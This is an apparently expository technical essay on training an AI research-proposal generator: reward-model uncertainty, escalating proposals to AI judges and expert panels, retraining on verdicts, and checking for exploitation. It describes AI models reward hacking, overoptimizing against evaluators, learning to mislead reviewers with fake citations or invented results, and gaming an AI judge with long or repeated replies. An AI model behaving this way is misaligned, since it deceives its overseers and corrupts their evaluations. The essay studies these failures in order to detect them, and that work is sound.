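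With ordinary instructions, 12 models on average approved 91.8% of the sound proposals but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. Telling them to reject anything not clearly strong reduced false approvals to 19.9%, but they then approved only 36.2% of the sound proposals. Accuracy averaged across the two groups was 59% with the ordinary instructions and 58% with the strict ones, so strictness mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. The bias toward approval also appeared when the researchers' own verdicts were used as the correct answers. By that standard, the models approved 64.8% of unsound proposals under the ordinary instructions.

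Models can detect gross flaws. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Such a judge could catch proposal C if its flaw is that obvious, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether proposal B is good.

### Newer models and measured results

TASTE and *SoundnessBench* tested models that have since had successors. Two benchmarks from October 2026 include newer ones, but they measure different abilities.

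*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight machine-learning problems, such as selecting training data. The model under test designed an experiment, a second model carried it out, and the first used the result to design the next. The outcome is a measured score on the task, and a model that needs half the computing time of the best human expert to reach the same score gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so findings about older models can go out of date quickly.

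But these models worked on a given problem and saw results after each attempt, while a reviewer has to judge a proposal before any results exist. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks this could be chance. In their test most similar to reviewing, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. The most accurate models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

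*RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether six models, including GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, could choose among experiments in advance. Each model read recent papers on language technology, proposed sets of five small experiments, forecast their outcomes and ranked them. Other AI agents then ran the experiments, and three AI auditors rated the value of the results. The forecasts can therefore be checked against measured results, but the rankings can only be checked against AI opinions formed after seeing those results. There is no human baseline for forecasting or ranking.

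The forecasts were more accurate than predicting the average success rate. The models' first choice was also the auditors' favorite in 38% of sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. However, always taking the experiment the model wrote first did about as well, with a difference of 3 percentage points (confidence interval −8 to 15).

Neither benchmark shows that newer models can judge unfamiliar proposals as well as experts can. If the reward model were right on only half of the uncertain pairs, a judge that is right 60% of the time would still help, but sending it 100 of those pairs would only raise the number of correct judgments from 50 to 60.

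For proposals that a computer can test, a pilot experiment may be better than an AI verdict. When an agent worked alone in Kanke's study, proposing and running five experiments cost about $15 on average, or $3 each. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used for their experts, $3 buys less than two minutes of expert time. A pilot can show that a method fails, but it cannot settle whether the question is worth asking.

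### A judge that can abstain

A judge with modest average accuracy can still be useful if it gives a verdict only where it is reliable. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, developed a way to do this with a limit on the error rate. The judge compares each pair twice, with the proposals in both orders. Let p₁ be its probability that B is better when B comes first, and p₂ the same probability when B comes second. With H for entropy, as before, their average and its uncertainty are

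p = (p₁ + p₂) / 2 and s = H(p)

Suppose the judge gives B a 90% chance when B comes first and 30% when it comes second. Either answer alone looks fairly confident, but the average is 60%, which makes s 0.97, close to its maximum of 1. The method treats this as a near tie, so the judge will probably abstain.

To set the cutoff for s, the developer needs calibration pairs with trusted verdicts and a maximum acceptable error rate α. The judge answers only when s is at or below the cutoff. The developer chooses the highest cutoff at which the calibration pairs that the judge answers satisfy

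errors + 1 ≤ α × pairs answered

With α = 10%, ten answers must contain no errors, and 50 may contain up to four. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next, unseen answer is wrong. If no cutoff meets the condition, the judge abstains on everything.

On MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, four judges were wrong on 22–27% of pairs when they had to answer all of them. With α set to 10%, their average error rate stayed just below 10%. The smallest judge then answered 25% of pairs and the largest 54%.

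The limit holds on average, and only if the calibration pairs and the new pairs are exchangeable (effectively random draws from the same source). A judge calibrated on published papers therefore has no guaranteed error rate on a generator's proposals. Even a judge calibrated on all of the generator's proposals has no guaranteed error rate on the uncertain ones, because they are not a random sample of those proposals.

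The limit also counts disagreement with expert verdicts that are wrong. If experts are right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated to the judge's, a perfect judge would still disagree with 20% of their verdicts. A 10% limit would make it abstain on almost everything. The developer could calibrate on only the clearest expert verdicts, but those pairs would be easier than the ones the judge has to decide, so the guarantee would no longer apply. Accepting a higher α is more honest.

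### Three tiers

A judge that can abstain fits between the reward model and the experts. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) used a similar cascade, in which a cheaper AI judge answers when it is confident and otherwise passes the case to a stronger one. This was often more precise than using the strongest judge for everything. Xu and colleagues suggest several levels of judge as a next step and also propose sending the most uncertain cases to people.

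The reward model first scores every research proposal. The AI judge then compares each uncertain proposal with one of established quality, in both orders and without the motivating question. If s is below the cutoff, the judge's verdict stands. Otherwise, the proposal goes to the experts.

Suppose the judge settles 40 of the 100 uncertain proposals. At 30 minutes each, the other 60 take the experts 30 hours, which leaves ten hours to check a random 20 of the 40 the judge settled. These checks should be part of the procedure from the start, because they are the only way to notice that the judge has become less reliable.

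### Errors that both models share

The AI judge doesn't help when it makes the same mistake as the reward model. If both rate proposal C highly because of its style, the judge's confidence keeps C from reaching the experts, and the agreement between the two models looks like independent support for the score.

Shared mistakes are likely if the reward model learned from AI-written ratings, as some of Gu and colleagues' reward models did, or if one company's models both write and judge the proposals. Kanke found that models' rankings agreed more with judges from the same provider than with judges from other providers. *IdeaScientist* also found that AI judges differed in how much they favored systems built on their own model family, so the developer can test for this bias and choose a judge with less of it.

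Using a model from a different provider does not remove errors that most models make. In Kanke's study, judges from all the providers tended to favor the experiment listed first and to rank obvious follow-ups higher. On average, their first choice was less likely than a random pick to be a non-obvious experiment that went beyond the original paper. A majority vote among the 12 models in *SoundnessBench* would also usually approve an unsound proposal, because nine of them approved more than 70% of such proposals.

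Training can make shared errors more common after calibration. Suppose 10% of the pairs that the judge answers involve a certain style of proposal, and the judge is wrong on 80% of those and right on all the others. Its overall error rate is then 8%, which is within a 10% limit. If the generator learns that this style earns high rewards, and the judge comes to see the style in 30% of the pairs it answers, the error rate rises to 24%, although neither the judge nor the cutoff has changed.

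### Testing the judge before relying on it

The developer should compare the AI judge's verdicts with experts' verdicts on the uncertain proposals themselves. A public benchmark score is not enough, because Fable 5's accuracy on TASTE varied between 31% and 69% depending on whether two proposals answered the same question.

Using the judge's choices instead of the reward model's changes the results only on pairs where the two disagree, so the experts can start with those. Suppose the two models disagree on 40 of 100 pairs, and the experts side with the judge on 26 and with the reward model on 14. Using the judge then raises accuracy on the 100 pairs by 12 percentage points, as measured by the experts' verdicts. If the judge were no better than the reward model, the experts would side with the judge on at least 26 of the 40 pairs only about 4% of the time. If each pair contains one new proposal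 and a full review takes 40 minutes, reviewing the 40 pairs takes about 27 hours of expert time.

The experts should also review a random sample of the pairs on which the two models agree. If they reject the shared choice in 7 of 20 such pairs, about 21 of the 60 agreements are probably wrong. Together with the 14 disagreements in which the experts rejected the judge's choice, this makes about 35 judge errors per 100 pairs, most of them shared with the reward model. Agreement between the two models would then be a poor reason to skip expert review.

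The second opinions used to measure the experts' reliability also provide a standard for the AI judge. If an outside expert agrees with the panel on 68% of pairs and the judge agrees on 66%, the judge could reasonably take one reviewer's place. If the judge agrees on only 52%, its verdicts are close to guesses, and the developer should leave the proposals on the waiting list until an expert can read them.

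The developer has to repeat the test whenever the judge changes and at regular intervals during training, each time using proposals the generator has written since the last test.

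## Training on the verdicts

The reviewers' verdict on an escalated proposal replaces the reward model's score for that proposal. The developer also retrains the reward model on the verdict, so that similar proposals may not need review later.

Xu and colleagues used the AI judge's verdicts only to replace the reward model's scores. When the judge picked a winner, their system set the gap between the two answers to 2, which corresponds to 88% confidence. Each answer's reward was its average gap to the three other answers to the same prompt, so a verdict changed two rewards, each by a third of the change in the gap. The team did not retrain the reward model on the verdicts, which they call a natural extension. Their results therefore show the benefit of better scores during training, but not how much a reward model can learn from the verdicts.

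### The training cycle

A developer who uses the verdicts in both ways repeats six steps:

1. The generator writes a batch of proposals.
2. The reward model scores each proposal and estimates its own uncertainty.
3. The developer selects proposals for review, most by expected gain and some at random.
4. The reviewers compare each selected proposal with one of established quality.
5. The developer retrains the reward model on the old data and the new verdicts, and tests it on verdicts held back for the purpose.
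6. The generator resumes training with the new reward model.

Researchers call this online training because the labels come from the current generator. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts it with offline training, which can use only what a fixed dataset covers.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of such a cycle on general instructions, without selecting by uncertainty. In each round, a large reward model stood in for the humans and labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. After one round, optimizing the generator far from its starting point drove the true score below zero, but after four rounds the score stayed positive at the same distance. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth.

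The reward model did best when the team trained it on the labels from all rounds, not just the latest ones or a sample. For the generator, restarting from the original version in every round was safest. When the team continued from the latest version instead, the generator overoptimized in the second round and never recovered, even though the reward model kept improving. A developer who finds a serious error in the reward model should consider going back to an earlier generator, since correcting the reward model may not repair the current one.

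These experiments used small models and a simulated labeller whose judgments never changed. They also used far more labels than an expert panel could supply. At 60 verdicts a week, 4,000 labels would take 67 weeks.

### Proposals awaiting a verdict

Xu and colleagues could let training wait for the judge's verdicts because the judge was a model that could take 200 requests a minute, and the system sent it about 92 to 276 of the 1,536 comparisons in a batch. They suggest adjusting the uncertainty threshold automatically to keep the number of requests within that limit. But experts may take days or weeks, so the developer has to decide what a pending proposal contributes to the next update.

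Suppose the generator writes four proposals for one question. Three are familiar and score 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. The fourth is pending, and is either B (score 0.50, eventual verdict 0.75) or C (score 0.80, eventual verdict 0.30) from the earlier example. With the penalty, B scores 0.20 and C scores 0.50, as before. The table gives the pending proposal's reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes similar proposals more likely if this difference is positive and less likely if it is negative.

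| Treatment while pending | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out of the update | no effect | no effect |
| Count it as a tie with the average of the others | 0 | 0 |
| Use the reward model's mean score | −0.11 | +0.11 |
| Use the penalized score | −0.34 | −0.11 |
| Give it zero | −0.49 | −0.49 |
| For comparison: the eventual verdict | +0.08 | −0.26 |

The mean score pushes the generator in the wrong direction on both B and C. The penalized score pushes it in the right direction on C, but discourages proposals like B three times as strongly as the mean score does, which brings back the problem that escalation is meant to solve. A reward of zero steers the generator away from unfamiliar ideas even more strongly. It would take six or seven favorable verdicts on proposals like B to offset one pending verdict.

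Leaving the proposal out and counting it as a tie have almost the same effect. They differ slightly if the algorithm, like the one Gu and colleagues used, also divides by the spread of rewards in the group. Counting the proposal as a tie adds a fourth reward at the average, which narrows the spread and makes the updates for the other three proposals about 15% larger. Leaving it out avoids this, so it is the better default.

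While unfamiliar proposals await review, the generator gets no feedback on them and improves only at familiar ones. When a verdict arrives, the developer can add it to the reward model's training data, and the generator benefits the next time it writes something similar. This is simpler than updating the generator on an old proposal that it might no longer write. A provisional tie should never go into the reward model's training data, where it would look as if experts had judged the two proposals equal.

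### Seeking and avoiding review

If the same idea earns more on average from reviewers than from the reward model, training favors whatever wording gets it reviewed. The size of the incentive is

Gain = change in the chance of review × (average verdict − automatic score)

Suppose an idea gets an automatic score of 0.60 and reviewers would rate it 0.70, only because they mark more generously. If odd phrasing raises the chance of review from 3% to 50%, it raises the expected reward by 0.47 × 0.10 = 0.047, nearly as much as the difference between neighboring familiar proposals in the last example. The generator would learn to write strangely, and reviewers would spend time reading the resulting proposals. If reviewers would rate the idea 0.50 instead, odd phrasing would lower the expected reward by 0.047, and the generator would learn to describe new ideas in stock phrases or stop proposing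 them.

Turning every verdict into a fixed reward gap can create incentives both to avoid review and to seek it. If experts prefer a proposal to its rival with probability p, an accurate reward model gives a gap of ln(p / (1 − p)), while verdicts worth 2 or −2 average 2(2p − 1). At p = 60%, both are about 0.4. At p = 95%, the reward model gives 2.9 and the verdicts average 1.8, so a clear winner scores higher without review. A clear loser, at p = 5%, scores higher with review because the verdicts average −1.8, while the reward model gives −2.9.

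The developer can reduce these incentives by putting verdicts and scores on the same scale. If reviewers rate the random sample of confidently scored proposals an average of 0.10 higher than the reward model does, the developer subtracts 0.10 from every verdict. Escalated proposals are unsuitable for calculating this adjustment because the review is supposed to correct the reward model's errors on them. If the reward model overrates proposals like C by 0.50, an adjustment based on those proposals would restore C's undeserved reward.

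Limiting the influence of wording also helps, for instance by running each proposal through a neutral rewriter like that of Gu and colleagues before estimating its uncertainty. Their evidence that rewriting improves the generator is modest. Terra preferred ideas from the full system to those from a version without rewriting in 45 of 76 comparisons, and chance alone would produce a majority at least that large about 7% of the time.

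Rescaling cannot remove the advantage of flawed proposals that look familiar enough to avoid review, so the developer needs separate checks for exploitation.

### Which verdicts reach the reward model

The developer selects which proposals get reviewed, so they are not a random sample of what the generator writes. If reviewers reject 70% of the proposals they see, the share of bad proposals in the whole batch could be much lower. This selection distorts the reward model less than it distorts a simple average of the verdicts, because the model learns how a verdict depends on the text. As long as the developer selects proposals by their text alone, the verdicts are still valid training examples. But if the model is too simple to be accurate everywhere, it will fit the kinds of proposals that get reviewed and be less accurate on the others.

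Selecting training examples by the verdict itself does more harm. Suppose reviewers favor 30 of 60 unfamiliar proposals and reject the other 30, and the developer keeps only the strongly confident verdicts. If that leaves 10 in favor and 20 against, the reward model learns that unfamiliar proposals are rejected two times out of three, although the reviewers were evenly split. It is better to keep all the verdicts and train less strongly on the unreliable ones, for example by setting the target probability for an 80% reliable verdict at 80% instead of 100%.

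To estimate averages for the whole batch, the developer again has to correct for uneven sampling, by weighting each verdict by one divided by the proposal's chance of review. In the earlier lottery, that gives a weight of 1 to the 45 proposals that were certain of a place and 17 to the 15 drawn from the other 255. A few verdicts then dominate the result. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted verdicts that would be as precise:

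Effective number = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 300² / 4,380 ≈ 21

Weighting therefore leaves 60 verdicts about as informative as 21. The developer has to record the chances of review at the time of selection, and weighting cannot correct for kinds of proposal that had no chance of review. Standard margins of error may also be too narrow because, as Liu and colleagues point out, earlier answers influence which comparisons people label next, and annotators differ in their preferences.

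The verdicts are also few compared with the original data. At 60 a week, a year yields 3,120 verdicts. If the developer added them to the 720,341 citation pairs that Tong and colleagues used, they would make up 0.4% of the total, and the model would nearly always follow the citations where the two disagree. Counting each verdict 50 times would raise the experts' share to 18%, but each mistaken verdict would also count 50 times. Pooling worked for Wolf and colleagues when all the labels came from one source and measured the same thing. Citations and expert verdicts measure different things, so a developer should test whether the citation pairs still help.

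### Labels from an earlier generator

A verdict can remain correct but become less useful as the generator moves on to other kinds of proposal. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even unlimited labels on the original generator's output may not solve this. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences perfectly will make its errors on the kinds of output the original generator rarely produced, which may be the kinds the current generator now produces.

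Their remedy is to give more weight to old pairs that the current generator would be likely to write:

Weight = (current probability of winner × current probability of loser) / (old probability of winner × old probability of loser)

If the winner is now three times as likely and the loser half as likely, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. Small differences multiply over long texts. If both proposals have 400 words and each word is 1% more likely than before, the weight is about 2,900, so a handful of pairs can dominate the training. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns 2,900 into 1.01.

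On a summarization task, three stages of training with this method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6% without any new labels. A large reward model again stood in for the human judges. The weights may not account for most of the gain, because the method also changed the term that keeps the generator near its starting point, so that it keeps the generator near its latest version instead. In a separate single run, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

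The formula also requires the old generator's probability for every text, which a developer does not have for papers written by people. It can only change the weights of existing labels, so if no old pair resembles proposal B, reweighting doesn't help and someone has to review B. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that keeps adapting the reward model to the generator's latest output during training, but it too starts from preferences about older text.

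New verdicts and regular retraining are therefore hard to avoid. A developer can decide when to retrain by testing the reward model on the latest random sample. If the model is clearly less accurate on that sample than on older proposals, the generator is now producing proposals unlike the labeled ones.

### What a few judgments can teach

With only 60 verdicts a week, it matters how little data a useful update needs. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried to learn a researcher's preferences from 15 comparisons. A language model first scores every proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. A general model of preferences then combines the scores:

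Preference for one proposal over another = sum of (weight × difference in score) + adjustments from conditional rules

A rule applies only to proposals with certain features. The 15 comparisons adjust the weights and can add personal rules, while the language model stays unchanged. The system keeps a new rule only if it improves predictions of the researcher's earlier choices without making any correct prediction wrong. Each choice is left out of the data used to predict it.

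Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each supplied 15 comparisons for learning and ten for testing. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right with the proposals in both orders, and more confident choices counted for more. The method scored 0.693, ahead of the best alternative at 0.642. A language model given the 15 comparisons in its prompt scored 0.479.

Most of this success came from the general model, which scored 0.680 without using any of the researcher's choices. Adjusting the weights left the score nearly unchanged at 0.679, and adding rules raised it to 0.693. With 70 test pairs, the gain from personal feedback amounts to about one more correct pair.

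Personal feedback helped more when Fan and colleagues used a smaller language model. The score rose from 0.538 with no comparisons to 0.580 after ten and 0.648 after 13, then fell to 0.613 after 15. Fifteen comparisons also did not make up for a worse starting model. When the team replaced its general model with each of three existing AI judges, the final scores ranged from 0.583 to 0.667. The general model had learned from a panel of AI judges that were shown how each line of research had later turned out.

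The method needs few labels because it adjusts only a few weights, but this also limits what it can learn. If B is strong in a way the six criteria don't cover, or if the language model gives B the wrong score for novelty, adjusting the weights won't fix the error.

Gu and colleagues took the opposite approach with TIGER and retrained a large language model separately on the ratings of two PhD researchers. Each researcher rated 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 research requests. The resulting reward models picked the idea that their researcher preferred in 76.6% and 80.0% of test pairs. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the team used the same pairs to choose the best version of each model.

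The two human researchers' labels were partly interchangeable, since a reward model trained on either researcher's labels predicted the other's preferences about 75% of the time. Models trained on AI ratings predicted the researchers' preferences only 46–67% of the time, although they also received different input. A developer who retrains on both expert and AI verdicts should therefore record the source of each verdict and check that the AI verdicts improve predictions of the experts' choices.

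Gu and colleagues then trained the generators without further input from the researchers. The two PhD researchers each compared their own generator's ideas with those of GPT-4.1, an older general model, and preferred their generator's in 19 of 30 and 17 of 30 comparisons. Chance alone would produce a combined result at least this good about 8% of the time. Neither researcher compared the ideas with the untrained generator's, so the human results don't show how much the training helped. Terra's choices are evidence that learned preferences add something to a general quality check, since it chose the full system's idea over one from a generator trained without the preference score in 51 of 76 comparisons.

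The panel in the earlier example would need 33 weeks to produce a fixed set of 2,000 ratings, and a frozen reward model cannot learn from new kinds of proposal that appear during training. A developer with a few dozen verdicts could start by adding a small correction to an existing reward model, as Fan and colleagues did, and retrain the whole model once there are hundreds or thousands. The new version should replace the old one only if it better predicts recent verdicts it was not trained on. With 50 such verdicts, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the developer may have to collect test verdicts for several weeks to detect a modest improvement.

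## Checking whether the generator still exploits its evaluators

Retraining the reward model on expert verdicts should make it harder to exploit. But the new reward model has errors of its own, and the generator may also learn what impresses the experts. The developer therefore has to keep checking whether higher scores still mean better research.

### Why fresh labels should help

Experts review the generator's current output, including kinds of text that Liu and colleagues point out may have been rare or absent in the reward model's original data. A penalty lowers the score of a flawed proposal like C without correcting the reward model, while an expert's verdict can also correct how the model scores later proposals with the same flaw.

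This works only if experts see such proposals before training makes them common. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to show how hard that can be. Suppose an AI judge overrates 100 bad outputs, which together make up 1% of what the generator writes. Each expert label corrects the judge only on the labeled output. If experts label the generator's ordinary outputs, there is still at least a 95% chance after 7,100 labels that enough errors remain for training to exploit. If the bad outputs make up only 0.1%, the same is true after 71,000 labels.

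The paper's alternative, envelope sampling, needs about 1,500 labels in either case to correct all 100 errors with 95% probability. The developer first trains a trial generator against the current judge, then draws outputs from it, giving extra weight to the less likely ones. After experts label these outputs, the developer corrects the judge and starts the real training from the original generator. Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this on clinical notes and on a task that measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Labeling envelope samples reduced reward hacking, but labeling the original model's outputs did not. The method assumes that true quality is fairly close to the judge's score, an assumption developers usually cannot verify.

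A developer of a proposal generator could train a trial generator hard against the reward model and send some of its proposals to experts. This check doesn't depend on the reward model's uncertainty, so it can expose errors that escalation would miss because the uncertainty is low. It requires an extra training run.

### Evidence from repeated labelling

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of the training cycle on chatbots, with crowdworkers in place of experts. To rule out the effect of having more data, they also tested two chatbots against each other, each trained on about 44,000 comparisons. One used only the original data. For the other, two-thirds of the comparisons involved answers from improved chatbots or answers that a reward model had selected. Crowdworkers clearly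 preferred the second chatbot.

Even with fresh labels, the reward models' scores were not fully trustworthy. When crowdworkers compared successive versions of the chatbots trained this way, their ratings did not match the improvement the reward models predicted.

Wolf and colleagues' simulated training cycle also left some overoptimization. They compared the full range of the reward model's scores with the true scores, because an average can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers. In every round, the two sets of scores grew further apart again once training had moved the generator far from its starting point.

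The strongest recent results come from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study. For each request, a language model with nine billion parameters wrote 16 answers. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicted which answer in each pair would be preferred, and the pair for which their predictions differed most went to a much larger reward model, which stood in for people and chose the better answer. The team updated both the reward model and the generator after every 64 choices. With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched conventional training on 200,000. The paper also extrapolates to a 1,000-fold gain in data efficiency at one million choices.

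Even constant relabelling did not guarantee steady progress. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. The team prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

The study also can't show whether the generator exploited its evaluator, because the same simulated evaluator both supplied the labels and measured the final performance. If the generator had learned to exploit a quirk of that evaluator, its measured performance would have gone up.

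These studies are good evidence that labels on current output reduce overoptimization. They are weaker evidence for escalation, where experts may supply only 60 verdicts a week. Bai and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues did not select comparisons by uncertainty, and Asghari and colleagues used thousands of labels. Xu and colleagues sent only uncertain pairs to a stronger judge but never retrained the reward model on its verdicts.

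### What penalties achieve

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, measured how long a penalty can delay overoptimization. Their reward model gives each answer a mean score and a standard deviation. They defined its uncertainty about an answer as the average overlap between that answer's range of likely scores and those of other answers, and subtracted ten times this overlap from the reward. To estimate true quality, they used a second reward model trained on a separate half of the preference data.

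With an ordinary reward model, estimated true quality began to fall after about 1,500 training steps. The penalty raised the peak and delayed the decline until about 3,000 steps, but did not prevent it. When the team made the penalty ten times larger, the generator failed to learn a stable strategy.

This definition of uncertainty has a weakness that matters for proposals like C. If two scores have the same standard deviation s, their overlap is

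Overlap = exp(−gap² / (8s²))

Two answers with equal means overlap completely, giving a value of 1. If one answer scores four standard deviations higher, the overlap is 0.14. A flawed proposal that scores far above all the others would therefore receive only a small deduction.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports a larger effect in a much simpler setting. A simulated agent moved around a grid where some squares were traps that gave a high visible reward but were bad for the true goal. Singha divided the agent's estimate of each action's value by a number that grew with uncertainty. In the largest grid, this cut visits to traps by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274 over the last 100 episodes. The visible reward fell from 166 to 1, mainly because the agent stopped collecting rewards from traps. In a smaller grid, the true reward rose from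 −19.8 to −4.0, so the penalty prevented most of the harm but did not make the agent successful.

Part of the uncertainty estimate came from disagreement among three simulated annotators. Singha had programmed one of them to rate the traps erratically, so high uncertainty marked the traps by design. A developer of a proposal generator has no guarantee that uncertainty will be high for the proposals that exploit its evaluators.

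Penalties are also sensitive to errors in the uncertainty estimate. Hahami and colleagues calculate that the variance estimated from a five-member ensemble typically has an error of about 71%. A penalty puts that error directly into the reward, while under escalation it affects which proposals the experts read but not the verdicts they give.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) takes the opposite approach and adds a bonus for uncertainty, to keep the generator from abandoning unfamiliar kinds of answer before anyone knows whether they are good. The method beat strong alternatives on several benchmarks, but it needs new labels throughout training. Without them, a bonus would reward proposals like C.

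A limited search found no study that compares penalizing with escalating on the same task. The results above come from different models, tasks and measures of quality, so they can't show which approach protects better against exploitation. A fair comparison would train four generators from the same starting point against the same reward model. One would have no protection, one would use a penalty, and one would use escalation with retraining. The fourth would combine the penalty with retraining on as many labels as the escalation generator used, but for randomly chosen proposals. It would show whether any advantage of escalation comes from choosing the right proposals or just from having more labels.

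### When experts approve of ideas that fail

Even if the reward model predicted expert verdicts perfectly, the generator could still overoptimize, because expert approval of a proposal is only a proxy for good research. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how much of that approval remains after someone carries out the idea.

Forty-three recruited researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea on their preferred topic in language technology. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers did not know whether an expert or the AI had written their idea. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a four-page paper, and could change experimental details but not the core method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, assessed the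 results. Other experts had rated the same ideas in an earlier study, before anyone carried them out. All ratings are on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

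Before the experiments, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four criteria. Afterwards, the human ideas scored higher on all four, but these differences were too small to rule out chance when each idea counted as one data point. The clearer result is that ratings of AI ideas fell significantly more on every criterion, with the overall rating falling by 2.0 points for AI ideas and 0.6 for human ones.

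Early ratings were also weak predictors of which ideas would do well. The correlation between an idea's overall rating before and after was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. These figures are imprecise because there were so few ideas, and noise in the ratings pulls them toward zero. For the AI ideas, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.3, which rules out a strong positive relationship.

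The written reviews help explain the gap. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how exciting that would be. Once they had results, they also noticed missing comparisons, weak evaluation methods and high computing costs. One AI idea excited a reviewer because it included a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer called this a weakness. Six AI ideas had their planned human evaluation replaced in this way, but excluding them did not change the main findings.

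The ideas were all about ways to prompt language models, and newer models may propose better ideas. But the gap appeared even though nobody had trained the AI agent on these reviewers' ratings. Training a generator on expert verdicts could widen the gap by rewarding ambitious promises that reviewers cannot check.

### Generators that mislead reviewers

Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained with human feedback became better at convincing evaluators when the models were wrong, although nobody had trained them to mislead. According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a detector trained to recognize deliberate deception did not work on this unintended kind, so a developer can't rely on such a detector to catch misleading proposals. The 2026 paper also found a milder form of reward hacking in released models that nobody had deliberately corrupted.

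A research proposal can mislead a reviewer who has ten minutes to read it, for example by citing papers that do not exist or describing pilot results that nobody obtained. One AI-generated idea in the study by Si and colleagues relied on data that turned out not to exist. If reviewers miss such errors and the developer trains the generator on their verdicts, the generator learns to make more of them. A second reviewer may not help, because both read the same text. Someone should check the references, data sources and claimed results before the review begins.

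Blocking one trick can also lead to another. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained a model to continue conversations, using a small AI judge to reward it. The model learned to write very long replies, repeat earlier lines word for word and offer several possible replies in parentheses. Filters stopped some of the simpler tricks, but new ones appeared once the reward also depended on length. All of the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger judge not used in training.

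### A separate panel

That result suggests we could detect exploitation by having evaluators judge the generator's work without influencing its training. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of the models to train the chatbot. The two models' scores agreed at first, but later the model used in training gave higher scores than the other. Bai and colleagues warn that the two models can still share errors.

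For research proposals, the second evaluator should be a panel of human experts who do not review escalated proposals. The developer must not train on their verdicts, and should not use them to choose between versions of the generator or to set the escalation rules, because that would select for proposals that appeal to this panel. These experts are less likely to share the regular reviewers' blind spots if they have more time, can look up references and come from different research groups.

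At regular intervals, the panel compares new proposals with ones the generator wrote before training began. Both proposals in a pair answer the same research question, and the panel does not know which is newer. The developer then compares the panel's choices with the reward model's.

The panel's mistakes pull its results towards 50%, so its figures will usually be lower than the reward model's even without exploitation. If the newer proposal really is better in a share w of the pairs, and the panel picks the better one with probability a, then

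Expected share of panel votes for newer proposals = a × w + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

Suppose the panel is right 80% of the time and compares 100 pairs at each check:

| Check | Pairs in which the reward model prefers the newer proposal | Expected panel result if the reward model is right | Actual panel result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 56% | 57% |
| 2 | 70% | 62% | 63% |
| 3 | 80% | 68% | 62% |
| 4 | 88% | 73% | 55% |

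With 100 pairs, the panel's result has a standard error of about five percentage points. The six-point shortfall at the third check could be chance, but chance can't plausibly explain the 18-point shortfall at the fourth. The fall from 63% to 55% would not be conclusive by itself, because both figures are uncertain. Comparing the panel's result with what the reward model implies therefore gives an earlier warning than waiting for a clear decline.

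A panel that was right only 62% of the time, like the TASTE researchers working alone, would miss the problem, because the expected result would rise only from 52% to 59% over the four checks. The panel therefore needs the full review procedure, with discussion. With two reviewers per pair and ten minutes per proposal, each check takes about 67 hours of expert time.

The panel should also judge a separate sample of the highest-scoring proposals, because Wolf and colleagues found errors there that averages did not reveal. Having the panel judge a few old pairs again at every check shows whether its standards have changed.

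### Carrying out some of the proposals

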